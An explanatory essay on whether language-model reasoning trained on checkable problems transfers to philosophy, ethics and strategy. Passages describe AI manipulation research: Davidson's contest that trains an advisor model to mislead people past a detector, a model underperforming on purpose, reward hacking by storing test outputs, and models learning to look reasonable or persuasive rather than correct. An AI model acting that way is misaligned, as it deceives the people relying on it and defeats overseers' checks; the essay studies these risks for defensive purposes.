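# Do reasoning skills trained on verifiable problems transfer to unverifiable ones?

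## What counts as verifiable, and what transfer means

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to write text of its own. Much of the recent progress in how these models reason has come from training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Answers to philosophical questions can't be checked this way. Nor can decisions about long-range strategy, because a government often chooses once and never learns what the other choice would have brought. Whether training on checkable problems also makes a model better at uncheckable ones is an open question, and psychologists have asked much the same about schoolchildren for over a century. The question now matters more in practice because some researchers hope to get trustworthy AI advice on uncheckable matters by training models where people can check the answers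 and relying on the skill to carry over.

Here, a question is verifiable if people can check its answer by a method they accept independently of the argument given for it. A reader who is convinced by an essay on free will hasn't checked its conclusion, because a misleading argument (one that makes a false conclusion look better supported than it is) might have been just as convincing. A question is unverifiable if no such check is available in time to train or grade anyone on it.

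### From machine-checked proofs to ethics

Verifiability is a matter of degree, and a machine-checked proof is about as verifiable as anything can be. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement accurately expresses the original question.

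Checking a program with tests is a little less reliable. Each test pairs an input with the output the program should return, and no set of tests covers every input. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such checks one-sided because a failure is evidence that the program is wrong, while a pass shows only that none of the faults under test turned up. A program that just stores the expected outputs would also pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reward, warns more generally that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable", since the check differs from the goal.

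A forecast about next month can't be checked until then, which is why *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability". A single outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. For example, the right forecast for rolling a six on a die is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast scores 0.69, while a forecaster who was certain of a six scores a perfect 0. Over many rolls, however, the 1/6 forecast averages 0.14 and the certain one averages 0.83.

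Forecasts that look fifty years ahead are harder to verify. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project asked forecasters how likely nuclear war was over the next 50 and 100 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the last of those answers won't be known until 2097. The foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score. It also observed that a quantity some agency measures reliably today may have no reliable measure by the time the forecast falls due.

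The outcome of a one-off strategic choice does not settle whether the choice was right. Suppose a government orders people to wear masks during an epidemic. We can later count the deaths, but not how many would have occurred without the order. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that comparing outcomes with and without a mandate can easily mislead, because governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might therefore still expect more deaths in the worlds with a mandate. Organisations still try to learn from such events. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how they do this in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, and describe a tension between the need to agree on an interpretation of history and the need to get it right.

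Ethical questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat an animal that had a good life, are among the least verifiable. Parts of this question can be checked. Biologists can study whether the animal felt pain, and logicians can look for contradictions in an argument. A contradiction refutes the argument, but finding none does not prove it right, just as passing its tests does not prove a program correct. If two philosophers agree on the facts and are both consistent but still disagree, there is no further method for settling the question that both must accept.

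The steps differ in more than one way. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check measures quality with little noise, and it can rank solutions by quality rather than only pass or fail them. A competition problem with an answer key has the first four. Checking next month's forecast is slow, and the result is a noisy measure of the forecast's quality. People don't agree on what a good answer to the ethical question is, and the other four properties depend on that agreement.

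### Why a check may be missing

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common habit of treating "hard-to-verify tasks" as one natural class. For the question of transfer, it is enough to separate three reasons why a task may lack a check: the check comes too late, it costs too much, or people don't agree on what would count as one.

Two methods partly address the delay before a forecast can be checked. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a model only information from before an event, then train it by scoring its forecast against what happened. This provides plenty of practice, but only on questions whose outcomes are already known. For unresolved questions, Karger and colleagues reward each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of a separate group with strong track records. On questions that did resolve, people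 rewarded this way were as accurate as people scored on outcomes. However, the method still rewards agreement with the group, which can be wrong even when its members are skilled.

Checking an answer can take a lot of labour or cause harm. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a new drug. The most informative test is to try it on a patient, who dies if the drug fails, while a test in a petri dish is safe but less informative. The strategic choice is the extreme case, because no one can rerun history to test it.

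More time or money cannot resolve the third reason, disagreement about what would count as a check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from "crisp", where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, to "fuzzy", where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even without a rule for it. The dangerous ones are those where human judgment is systematically flawed. Even when experts agree, they can be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that does not exist, and a grader who relied on their consensus would have marked the right answer wrong. The reliability of ground truth, the accepted correct answer against which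 a grader compares a response, therefore depends on the method used to establish it.

None of this means that an unverifiable question has no right answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the word in that stronger sense. He defines a task's reliability ceiling, R\*, as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input settles, and splits the shortfall in two:

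1 − R\* = δr + δu

δr is the part that more information could remove, and δu is the part that depends on taste or another factor with no fixed value. A formal proof has neither. A medical diagnosis has only δr, since more tests would help, and Majumdar classes it as "ideally verifiable". Creative writing has δu, which makes it "unverifiable". The number of people pandemics will kill in the next century would also be ideally verifiable, because it is a definite number, but nobody can train a model on it this year. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths would deny that ethics has any δu. Training is limited by access to the answer, whatever one believes about whether the answer exists.

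### How a language model learns to reason

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, they feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, sound or unsound. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question rather than, for example, adding more questions.

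The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring method gives the response a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. The scoring method therefore determines which responses training favors.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, use the simplest version for mathematics. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A rule then compares the boxed answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Text outside the box doesn't directly affect the reward, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and a good derivation with a slip in its last line gets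 0.

The main alternative is a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences. People pick the better of two responses, and developers train the reward model to give that one the higher score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so if A scores one point higher, that chance is about 73%. The reward model that Yin and colleagues use scores the whole response without using a reference answer, so a developer can apply it to an essay on ethics as well as to an arithmetic problem. However, because its scores reflect what people liked, it can give a bad argument a high score when people sometimes like such arguments.

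*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the two methods as complements. The verifiable reward is less noisy, but it usually measures a narrow kind of quality and may be rare. If a problem is so hard that every response is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the attempt. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that where no check exists, any improvement has to come from generalization or from weaker means such as imitation.

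### What might transfer, and how far

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. It is near if the tasks are alike and far if they differ in content, form or setting. For a model trained on competition algebra, a new algebra problem is very near and a geometry problem is fairly near. An essay on whether a state should sign a treaty is far in content, form and setting, because the subject is new, the answer is several pages of prose instead of a number, and some of the material may come from people with an interest in the outcome. Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, out-of-distribution generalization, for how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

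Under this definition, training must cause the change in performance elsewhere, so a correlation between abilities is not evidence of transfer. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at law exams too, but larger models with better pretraining do better at most things. To test for transfer, an experimenter needs copies of one model that differ only in their training. Yin and colleagues compared such copies, holding the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed while varying the prompts and the reward. Training can also make performance elsewhere worse, which is called negative transfer. Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody can directly grade the result of far transfer to an unverifiable question, so developers have to predict how the training will generalize.

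Training might transfer knowledge, a reasoning skill or a disposition. Suppose a model trained on probability problems reads that nuclear war has a 1% chance each year and is therefore a remote worry for this century. Tetlock and colleagues use the same figure to explain how risk accumulates. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a hundred years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. The formula is knowledge. Recognizing that it applies to the claim about war, and that the result depends on independence between years, takes a reasoning skill. Checking the claim without being asked is a disposition. A model may know the formula and be able to apply it, but still accept the claim without checking it.

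An experimenter can partly separate knowledge, disposition and skill by testing a copy of the model that lacks the training. If the copy catches up when given the relevant formula, the training mainly added knowledge. If it catches up when told to check its work, the training mainly changed a disposition. Any gap that remains after both is the best candidate for a skill.

Knowledge and habits probably differ in how widely they transfer. Facts about algebra don't help with ethics, but a habit of checking could apply almost anywhere, though an ethical question offers less to check against. Bad habits could transfer too. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that RLVR gives a model an incentive to guess when it is unsure, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. One remedy is to ask the model for its confidence and add a Brier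 score for that number to the reward.

### Telling better judgment from more suspicion

Resistance to misleading arguments is one of the abilities people most want to transfer, but it is easy to measure badly. A human or machine judge that rejects every argument will never fall for a misleading one. The useful ability is discrimination, which means telling misleading arguments from sound ones. This differs from bias, the tendency to call arguments misleading regardless of their quality.

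Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates the two. Imagine that each argument produces some level of suspicion in the judge, and that the judge flags it as misleading when the level passes a threshold. Misleading arguments produce more suspicion on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so any threshold lets some misleading arguments through and catches some sound ones. The hit rate is the share of misleading arguments that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the judge flags. Discrimination is then

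d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) about −0.52. The result is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the arguments apart.

Suppose a judge takes a course in spotting bad arguments. The last row of the table gives a different outcome for comparison.

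| | Misleading arguments flagged | Sound arguments flagged | d′ | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 70% |
| After the course | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | 67.5% |
| If discrimination had improved | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | 77.5% |

The judge has become more willing to flag arguments but no better at telling them apart. A test made up only of misleading arguments would still show a gain of 15 percentage points. The criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures where the judge sets its threshold for flagging an argument. It falls from 0 to −0.52, which means the judge now flags arguments at a lower level of suspicion.

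The formula assumes bell curves of equal width. When judges give ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on one threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen misleading argument gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) uses it to measure how well ordinary readers tell a lawyer's legal advice from a language model's, apart from any tendency to name one source more often. The judge in the table would have an AUC of about 0.77 both before and after the course.

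Language models also show shifts in bias with little change in discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested how the standing instructions that developers give a model affect whether it complies with a request or refuses it. Across 13 models, the type of instruction had a much larger effect on the criterion than on d′ (0.29 against 0.08 on partial eta-squared, a measure of effect size). Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied 14 models that graded answers to questions about images. The models became more trusting when a plain justification accompanied an answer. They rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often and right answers 10.7 points less often, with no clear change in average d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so most of the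 change would not show up in accuracy alone.

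## The proposal to train where answers can be checked

The proposal grew out of the narrower problem of how to stop a persuasive AI system from misleading the people who rely on it. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, circulated a draft of *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* in 2022 and published it in 2023. He credited many of the ideas to conversations with Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change society. Davidson was concerned that developers who can't recognize manipulation may reward a model for it during training, and that a model with harmful aims might achieve them by persuading people. Other researchers had already suggested having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but Davidson worried that both might mislead the judge. He proposed studying persuasion on questions with known answers, then applying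 the results to questions without known answers.

### Davidson's detector

The design starts from existing text, such as 500 true statements and 500 false ones, all controversial or not obvious, with ten justifications for each. A language model compares the 5,000 justifications of truths with those of falsehoods and proposes features that are more common in one group. A feature might be a key word that changes its meaning halfway through the argument. People check that the features are really there, and a detector model then learns to point them out in new text.

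The detector can also report how much the features matter. In Davidson's example, an argument's features are together three times as likely to appear with a false claim as with a true one. If half of all such claims are false, this one has a 75% chance of being false. If only one in ten is false, the chance is 25%. A reader needs to know both the ratio and how common false claims are, and developers can measure these only where they know the answers. For an ethical question, both numbers would have to come from other subjects.

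Existing text won't contain arguments nobody has thought of yet, so Davidson adds a contest. An advisor model receives a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and argues that it is true. A person who probably doesn't know the answer reads the argument and the detector's comments, then decides whether to accept the claim. The advisor is rewarded whenever the person accepts, even if the claim is false, so training favors misleading arguments that the detector misses. After about 100 rounds, developers search the record for new warning signs, teach them to the detector and restart the contest. Davidson compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes while another learns to spot them. Because the contest gives the advisor practice at deceiving people, developers would release a version without that training and use the detector to monitor it.

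Davidson expects this contest to reward what he calls asymmetric persuasion techniques, which work much better for true conclusions than for false ones. Deduction from premises that the listener can check is an example, because no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Symmetric techniques work about equally well for both. If advisors sometimes use an asymmetric technique, its presence is evidence that the claim is true, so the detector learns to recognize it. Advisors with true claims then win more often when they use the technique, so training teaches them to use it. The detector comes to treat symmetric techniques as warning signs, so advisors win more often without them. Advisors with false claims can then only imitate the asymmetric technique.

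The outcome depends on whether the detector learns to spot imitations faster than advisors learn to produce them. Davidson describes this as a race and does not show that the detector must win. The argument could also fail if advisors avoided asymmetric techniques even when their claims were true, because the detector would then never learn to expect them. Davidson thinks this is unlikely because the training rewards each conversation separately, so an advisor that held back would lose reward now for the sake of later rounds.

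People have to be able to understand each feature on the detector's list, which lets them judge for themselves whether it is a bad sign in a new subject. Davidson compares this to imitative generalization, the idea of using machine learning to search for written advice that helps people do a task. He argues that because people apply the advice, developers can use it on somewhat different questions without trusting a model to generalize. He also considers detectors that rely on patterns people can't understand. These might catch more, but nobody could check whether their reasoning still held in a new setting.

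Davidson acknowledges three limits. Some tactics may depend on the subject, such as a false assurance about code in an unfamiliar programming language, and developers couldn't learn to spot them in advance. If a model never mentions anything good about a group, no single text would reveal it. A model might also perform badly on purpose during the contest. To reduce the first problem, Davidson suggests using claims that closely resemble the model's real work, such as disputed evaluations of a safety plan that a long investigation later settled. This reduces how far the skill has to transfer, but only in subjects where a long investigation can settle the dispute.

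### Dai's objection and Finnveden's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, asked in response to the post whether the method would work in philosophy. The detector depends on a list of claims that people confidently judge true or false, and philosophers have no such list. They also lack a clear account of which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Dai suggested that philosophy, or particular topics within it, may have its own deceptive tactics that training on other subjects would not uncover. For example, a thought experiment may persuade people because of a detail that should not matter, and a detector's training data on science and history might contain no examples of this.

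Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who had commented on Davidson's draft, compared the idea with the alternatives. Where there is no feedback from the world, he expects developers to fall back on training models to imitate human reasoning. A model could predict what people would write, produce arguments they would think are good, or predict what they would think after much longer reflection. At best, these methods would give people conclusions they would eventually have reached themselves. Finnveden saw few plausible ways to do better. One was to find epistemic practices (ways of forming and testing beliefs) that work on questions with plenty of feedback and apply them to questions with little. Davidson's detector does this for one such practice, noticing how an argument could mislead.

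Finnveden added that people already depend on this kind of transfer. Natural selection favored genes that helped our ancestors get things done, and those genes also made us much better at philosophy than our ape ancestors. This is good evidence that some transfer is possible, but weaker evidence about training a language model, since evolution took millions of years and worked on brains. Dai agreed that the approach could help but thought philosophy might partly need a different kind of thinking from empirical subjects.

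Finnveden returned to the subject in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He distinguishes AI that helps people understand the world, through forecasting, policy analysis, strategy and philosophy, from AI that helps them build things such as software, drugs and robots. Builders usually get better feedback and can rely more on precise mathematical models. Their problems also split more easily into specialised parts, while understanding the world draws on messy evidence from many fields. Questions in the first group tend to be more political, so people have to correct for bias when answering them. Finnveden accepts exceptions to all four differences. He also warns that the procedures that lead people to the truth on these questions may differ from those that work in technical fields.

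If he is right, developers should choose their checkable questions carefully. RLVR mostly uses mathematics and programming, which have the quick feedback and precise models that he associates with building. Forecasts about wars and elections can eventually be checked too, but forecasters have to weigh messy evidence and resist political bias to get them right. A model trained on such forecasts would learn skills closer to those that questions of strategy require, though its training would be slower and noisier.

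### Shulman's plan for selecting ways of reasoning

Shulman's own version doesn't depend on a detector. It compares whole ways of reasoning and keeps those that do best. A blogger who writes under a pseudonym, Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought from July 2026, calls it arguably the most promising plan and describes it roughly as follows:

1. Developers train several superintelligent models, each with a different "epistemic constitution", a broad approach to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to general theories. They might also differ in how far they prefer a simple hypothesis to one that fits the data more closely.
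2. Developers compare the models on questions with answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful models the philosophical questions. They may combine the answers of several models, so that the quirks of one constitution don't decide the result.

Shulman explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, that developers would write the rules in ordinary language and a model would judge whether a piece of reasoning follows them. The AI company Anthropic already used a similar method, constitutional AI, for rules of conduct such as not lying. One of Shulman's candidate rules is to ask how you would judge the evidence if it favored the other political side. Another is to state a hypothesis before seeing the data, which he points out has already improved science. By his account, only about half of the studies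 in prestigious journals replicate. Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing before anyone knows the results, replicate about as often as their statistics imply.

He wants the final set of rules to be small and simple, because a long enough rulebook could just list the answers. Developers would then test the rules by training a model to deceive people while following them. If the model succeeds, the rules need improvement. Developers would also test the rules on history, for example by giving a model only the data available in 1900 and checking whether its reasoning could predict quantum mechanics. They would wait until after these tests to extend the rules to questions such as what is good.

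When developers try many constitutions, luck can inflate the best score. Suppose they test 100 constitutions on 200 questions, and each constitution gives a model a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. If the models' errors are independent, the top score will be about 78% by luck alone. Developers can detect the inflation by testing the winner on new questions, but these are scarce where they matter most. Shulman notes that there is only one history. Once training has corrected a model's forecasts about quantum mechanics, for instance, it has also given the model a hint about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

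A larger difficulty is that the tests can only choose between rules that affect the checkable answers. Two models might differ only in whether a strong intuition about a particular case can overturn a general moral principle. They may prove theorems and forecast elections equally well, but disagree about whether it is wrong to eat an animal that had a good life. Testing them on more theorems would not help developers choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a model may need the right starting intuitions as well as good rules, but suggests that superintelligent models may at least avoid some common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

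A reader of the Forethought newsletter objected that if checkable and uncheckable subjects differ, developers should try to adjust for the differences instead of extrapolating. The author replied by adding a test of whether the models also get the right answers in philosophical cases where people are confident which view is right. That test could separate the two models in the example, but the reader asked how anyone would decide which answers to label as right. The test also favors models that share today's confident opinions, even if some of those opinions are mistaken.

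### Rival plans and what they assume

Bentham's Bulldog thinks superintelligent models might become good at philosophy without a special plan from developers, much as evolution produced philosophers without selecting for philosophy. This possibility relies on transfer more than Shulman's plan does, because nobody chooses the way of reasoning that is supposed to transfer. Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that better reasoning only makes beliefs more consistent, which would not help a model that starts from false beliefs.

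*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 essay, suggests as a baseline that developers train models to imitate the most reasonable people of every ideology, then have the models do research and debate for a long time. If the copies are faithful, trusting them is at least as good as trusting those people. The plan assumes that such people would get closer to the truth with more time. It doesn't require skills to transfer from mathematics or forecasting, but it does require a model to generalize within philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith writes that philosophy looks a lot like an attempt to deal with out-of-distribution generalization, because it extends concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, people learn what "the same person" means from people who each have one body, and philosophers ask whether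 an exact copy would count. A model that imitates philosophers has to extend the concept as they would, and it may not be able to work out how from old examples.

Developers could instead reward a model for arguments that philosophers rate highly. The model might then find arguments that no philosopher would have written, but the method assumes that the raters can tell a sound argument from a convincing one. If they miss an error, the model is rewarded for writing more persuasively but not for removing the error. Michael Dickens, who writes essays on AI and ethics, warns that such training would produce arguments that sound persuasive to philosophers, whether or not they are correct. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises the same concern about conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an explanation clarifies anything or is merely satisfying. Something similar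 may have happened in an experiment with questions about stories, where the reward model never saw the stories. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* concludes that the reward model couldn't reward correctness but probably still rewarded plausible arguments.

One way to reduce the problem is to grade how a model reasons and to avoid subjects on which the graders already have opinions. For instance, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes asking how student loan policies affect university enrollment, but not whether guns should be legal. Graders would look at how the model revises its conclusions in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. The plan relies on these skills transferring from work people can grade to much harder work they can't. One risk, according to the essay,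 is that a model learns only to make its reasoning look reasonable to people.

Dickens has sketched a different remedy, which is to penalise persuasiveness directly. People rate a model's arguments, and the model gets a penalty when their approval is provably a mistake. Davidson's advisor, by contrast, earns a reward for convincing people of a falsehood, and developers then keep it from the public. Dickens thinks his sketch probably wouldn't work and isn't sure whether it would reduce or increase risk. Developers can apply the penalty only where they can prove the raters wrong, so any benefit in ethics would have to come from transfer. A model might also learn to be careful only on questions where someone could catch it out.

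Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that human philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the models. Once the models surpassed most philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would later grade the one after that. The proposal assumes that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. Most philosophers can see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, was very good, though few could write as well as he did. A reader of the Forethought newsletter saw no obvious reason to believe that the assumption holds in general.

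The ladder needs no transfer from checkable subjects, but each grader's judgment must carry over to work better than its own. Mistakes can also build up. If each handover had an independent 5% chance of adding an unnoticed error, ten handovers would have about a 40% chance of adding at least one. Forethought describes the general problem as a regress in which small errors in the first AI judges may grow instead of shrinking. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions they share. This would catch errors peculiar to one ladder, but not those that all of them inherited from the same philosophers. The ladders might also never reach the same conclusions, because an ideal follower of Kant may reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian.

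The last rival approach turns parts of philosophy into proofs. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* (2026), Dickens points out that some important results in ethics are proofs that a set of attractive principles leads to an unwelcome conclusion. In 1970, for example, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for social choice can always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's right to decide some private matters. Such a proof shows that people must give something up, but not what. People can check the proof without relying on reasoning skills to transfer to philosophy, but they still have to judge whether the axioms capture what matters and whether the result is interesting.

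Dickens tried the idea by asking Anthropic's model Claude for new impossibility proofs in three short sessions. He found one result somewhat interesting but obvious. Another followed directly from a definition, and the third was a trivial special case of Sen's theorem. Three quick attempts with a model from early 2026 are weak evidence of what later models can do. But a reader who had also tried using language models for formal philosophy reported that they were surprisingly bad at it, even at the mathematical parts. The reader had expected more of their mathematical skill to carry over, and suggested that it may not have because their training text contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy.

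## Arguments in theory for and against transfer

Whether skill in mathematics or forecasting should help with philosophy depends partly on what philosophy is. If philosophers use much the same methods as other researchers, a model that has mastered those methods elsewhere may already have most of the skills it needs. Its success elsewhere is weaker evidence that it can do philosophy if philosophers do something different that nobody can yet describe. Much of the theoretical dispute about transfer belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works when it does.

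### The argument from evolution

Finnveden and Bentham's Bulldog both appeal to human evolution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favored ancestors who solved practical problems, such as finding food. It didn't reward correct views about philosophy.
2. Humans can do philosophy anyway, and have got some of it right.
3. Training a model on checkable problems resembles selection for practical success.
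4. So such training may also produce an ability to do philosophy.

Dai defended the second premise in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), writing that philosophy works better than anyone should have expected. His main example is probability. People once had no concept of it, but they worked out the value of gambles, then how to revise a degree of belief in light of evidence, and later found problems in those theories. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age.

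Probability is close to mathematics, however, and a proof or a run of lost bets can expose a mistake in it. Its history is good evidence that minds shaped by practical problems can do the more checkable parts of philosophy, but weaker evidence about ethics, where philosophers still dispute what would count as progress. Philosophy's record is also hard to judge because, as a commenter on Dai's essay pointed out, people stop calling a question philosophy once it has a definite answer, as happened with physics and psychology. This makes philosophy look less successful than it has been, but the methods that settled those earlier questions have not settled the ones that remain.

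Dai offered three explanations of why humans can do philosophy. Almost any intelligent mind might be able to do it, the ability might be a side effect of selection for something else, or humans might just have been lucky. Training on checkable problems would probably transfer to philosophy if the first explanation is true and probably fail to if the third is. It is hard to tell from the human case which is right, because only a species that can do philosophy asks why it can, so we would see our own success even if a thousand other intelligent species had failed.

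Dai argued against the first explanation by describing an agent that always maximizes expected utility and starts from a fixed prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. This agent might predict and plan well enough to score very highly on checkable questions. But it would be unable to do this kind of philosophy, because it interprets all evidence in light of its prior and so could never conclude that the prior was a mistake. Language models aren't built like this, and they learn from text in which people question their own assumptions, so the example shows only that the gap is possible.

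Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, has described how the ability to do philosophy might have arisen as a side effect of practical judgment. People who choose between options have to judge what would happen if they took each one, and Williamson argues in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019) that thought experiments call for the same kind of judgment. For instance, suppose that at three o'clock someone sets a watch by a clock that had stopped at three. Most philosophers say that this person doesn't know the time, and Williamson sees no reason to think that they use a special mental faculty to reach that answer. If he is right, a model that learns to predict the results of actions also learns part of what a philosopher does.

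The explanation works less well for ethics. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for organs. People who agree that five would live and one would die still disagree about whether the killing would be right, and better predictions wouldn't settle that. Natural selection did shape moral feelings, but it favored those that helped people leave descendants, whether or not those feelings were correct.

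Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI developers have an advantage over evolution because they can aim for philosophical ability directly. That advantage is limited by how well developers can recognize good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether some philosophical insights require consciousness, so that a model that has never felt pain might not see why pain is bad. Such a model might still learn the human view from its training text, but it would not have worked out the answer itself.

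### Good reasoners and poor philosophers

A second argument for transfer is that people who reason well about one subject tend to reason well about others, perhaps because many subjects draw on the same intelligence and care. If training on checkable problems improves these shared abilities, it should improve philosophical reasoning too. When someone made a version of this argument to Dai, citing Dai's skill at philosophy, programming and cryptography, he replied that many cryptographers were far better than he was at technical work but far worse at philosophy, or not interested in it. Cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful, so he concluded that philosophy must need something more, perhaps good philosophical intuitions.

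Both the argument and the reply rely on selected examples, which can mislead. Suppose that technical and philosophical ability both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across the whole population. Among people in the top 1% for technical ability, only about one in five would also be in the top 2% for philosophy. Someone who met many brilliant cryptographers would find that most of them were not outstanding philosophers, even though they would be about ten times as likely as other people to be outstanding. Dai's observation therefore shows that technical brilliance doesn't guarantee philosophical ability, but it is compatible with a strong link between the two.

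It is also hard to tell who is bad at philosophy. Dai counts a lack of interest in philosophy as a serious philosophical error, but an uninterested cryptographer might do well if they tried. That person may lack the disposition to do philosophy rather than the skill.

The original argument is weakest where it assumes that training improves whatever the subjects share. A correlation between abilities isn't evidence of transfer, because differences between people could come from genes or upbringing, which a course in mathematics doesn't change.

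### Williamson on why philosophy isn't special

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, makes a more general argument from Williamson's view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If that is right, the essay argues, AI that can automate the natural sciences and mathematics can automate philosophy too. The essay adds that, on Williamson's view, philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than the visions of a few geniuses, so many copies of a model could work on it at once. It nevertheless says that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

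Williamson supports his view by answering the usual reasons for thinking philosophy special. One is that philosophers work without experiments, but so do mathematicians. A critic may reply that mathematicians have proofs. Williamson answers that every proof starts from unproved axioms. In 1907 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we believe the axioms largely because we can see that their consequences are true. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and Williamson thinks philosophers can support their general principles in the same way.

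Williamson also argues that scientists often make progress by building better simplified models rather than by discovering laws, so a lack of laws doesn't set philosophy apart from much of science. A biologist who wants to know why species don't have three sexes, for example, can model a species that does and see what goes wrong. Philosophers build models of knowledge and meaning, and Williamson considers today's far better than those of 1950.

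In *Is Philosophy Exceptional?*, Mizrahi and Dickinson studied how philosophers argue by searching 435,703 journal texts for indicator words. They counted "necessarily" and "certainly" as signs of deduction, "probably" as a sign of induction, and phrases such as "best explain" as signs of abduction. Deduction was the most common form, but its lead over the other two has steadily shrunk. They also cite the philosopher Joshua Knobe's study of papers about the mind, in which 62% of a sample from 1960 to 1999 used no empirical methods, compared with 12% of a sample from 2009 to 2013. These results fit the view that philosophy resembles science, but the word counts are a rough guide because "certainly" often just adds emphasis. The word counts also don't measure whether philosophers who argue like scientists are right as often as scientists.

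Even if Williamson is right about philosophy, the conclusion about AI doesn't follow. Sciences differ a lot, and a brilliant mathematician would need years of further training to diagnose kidney disease, including seeing which patients recovered. Developers can train models in mathematics and medicine partly because both fields offer feedback on whether an answer is right. For those skills to transfer to philosophy, a model would have to learn methods in other fields that it could then use in philosophy without further correction.

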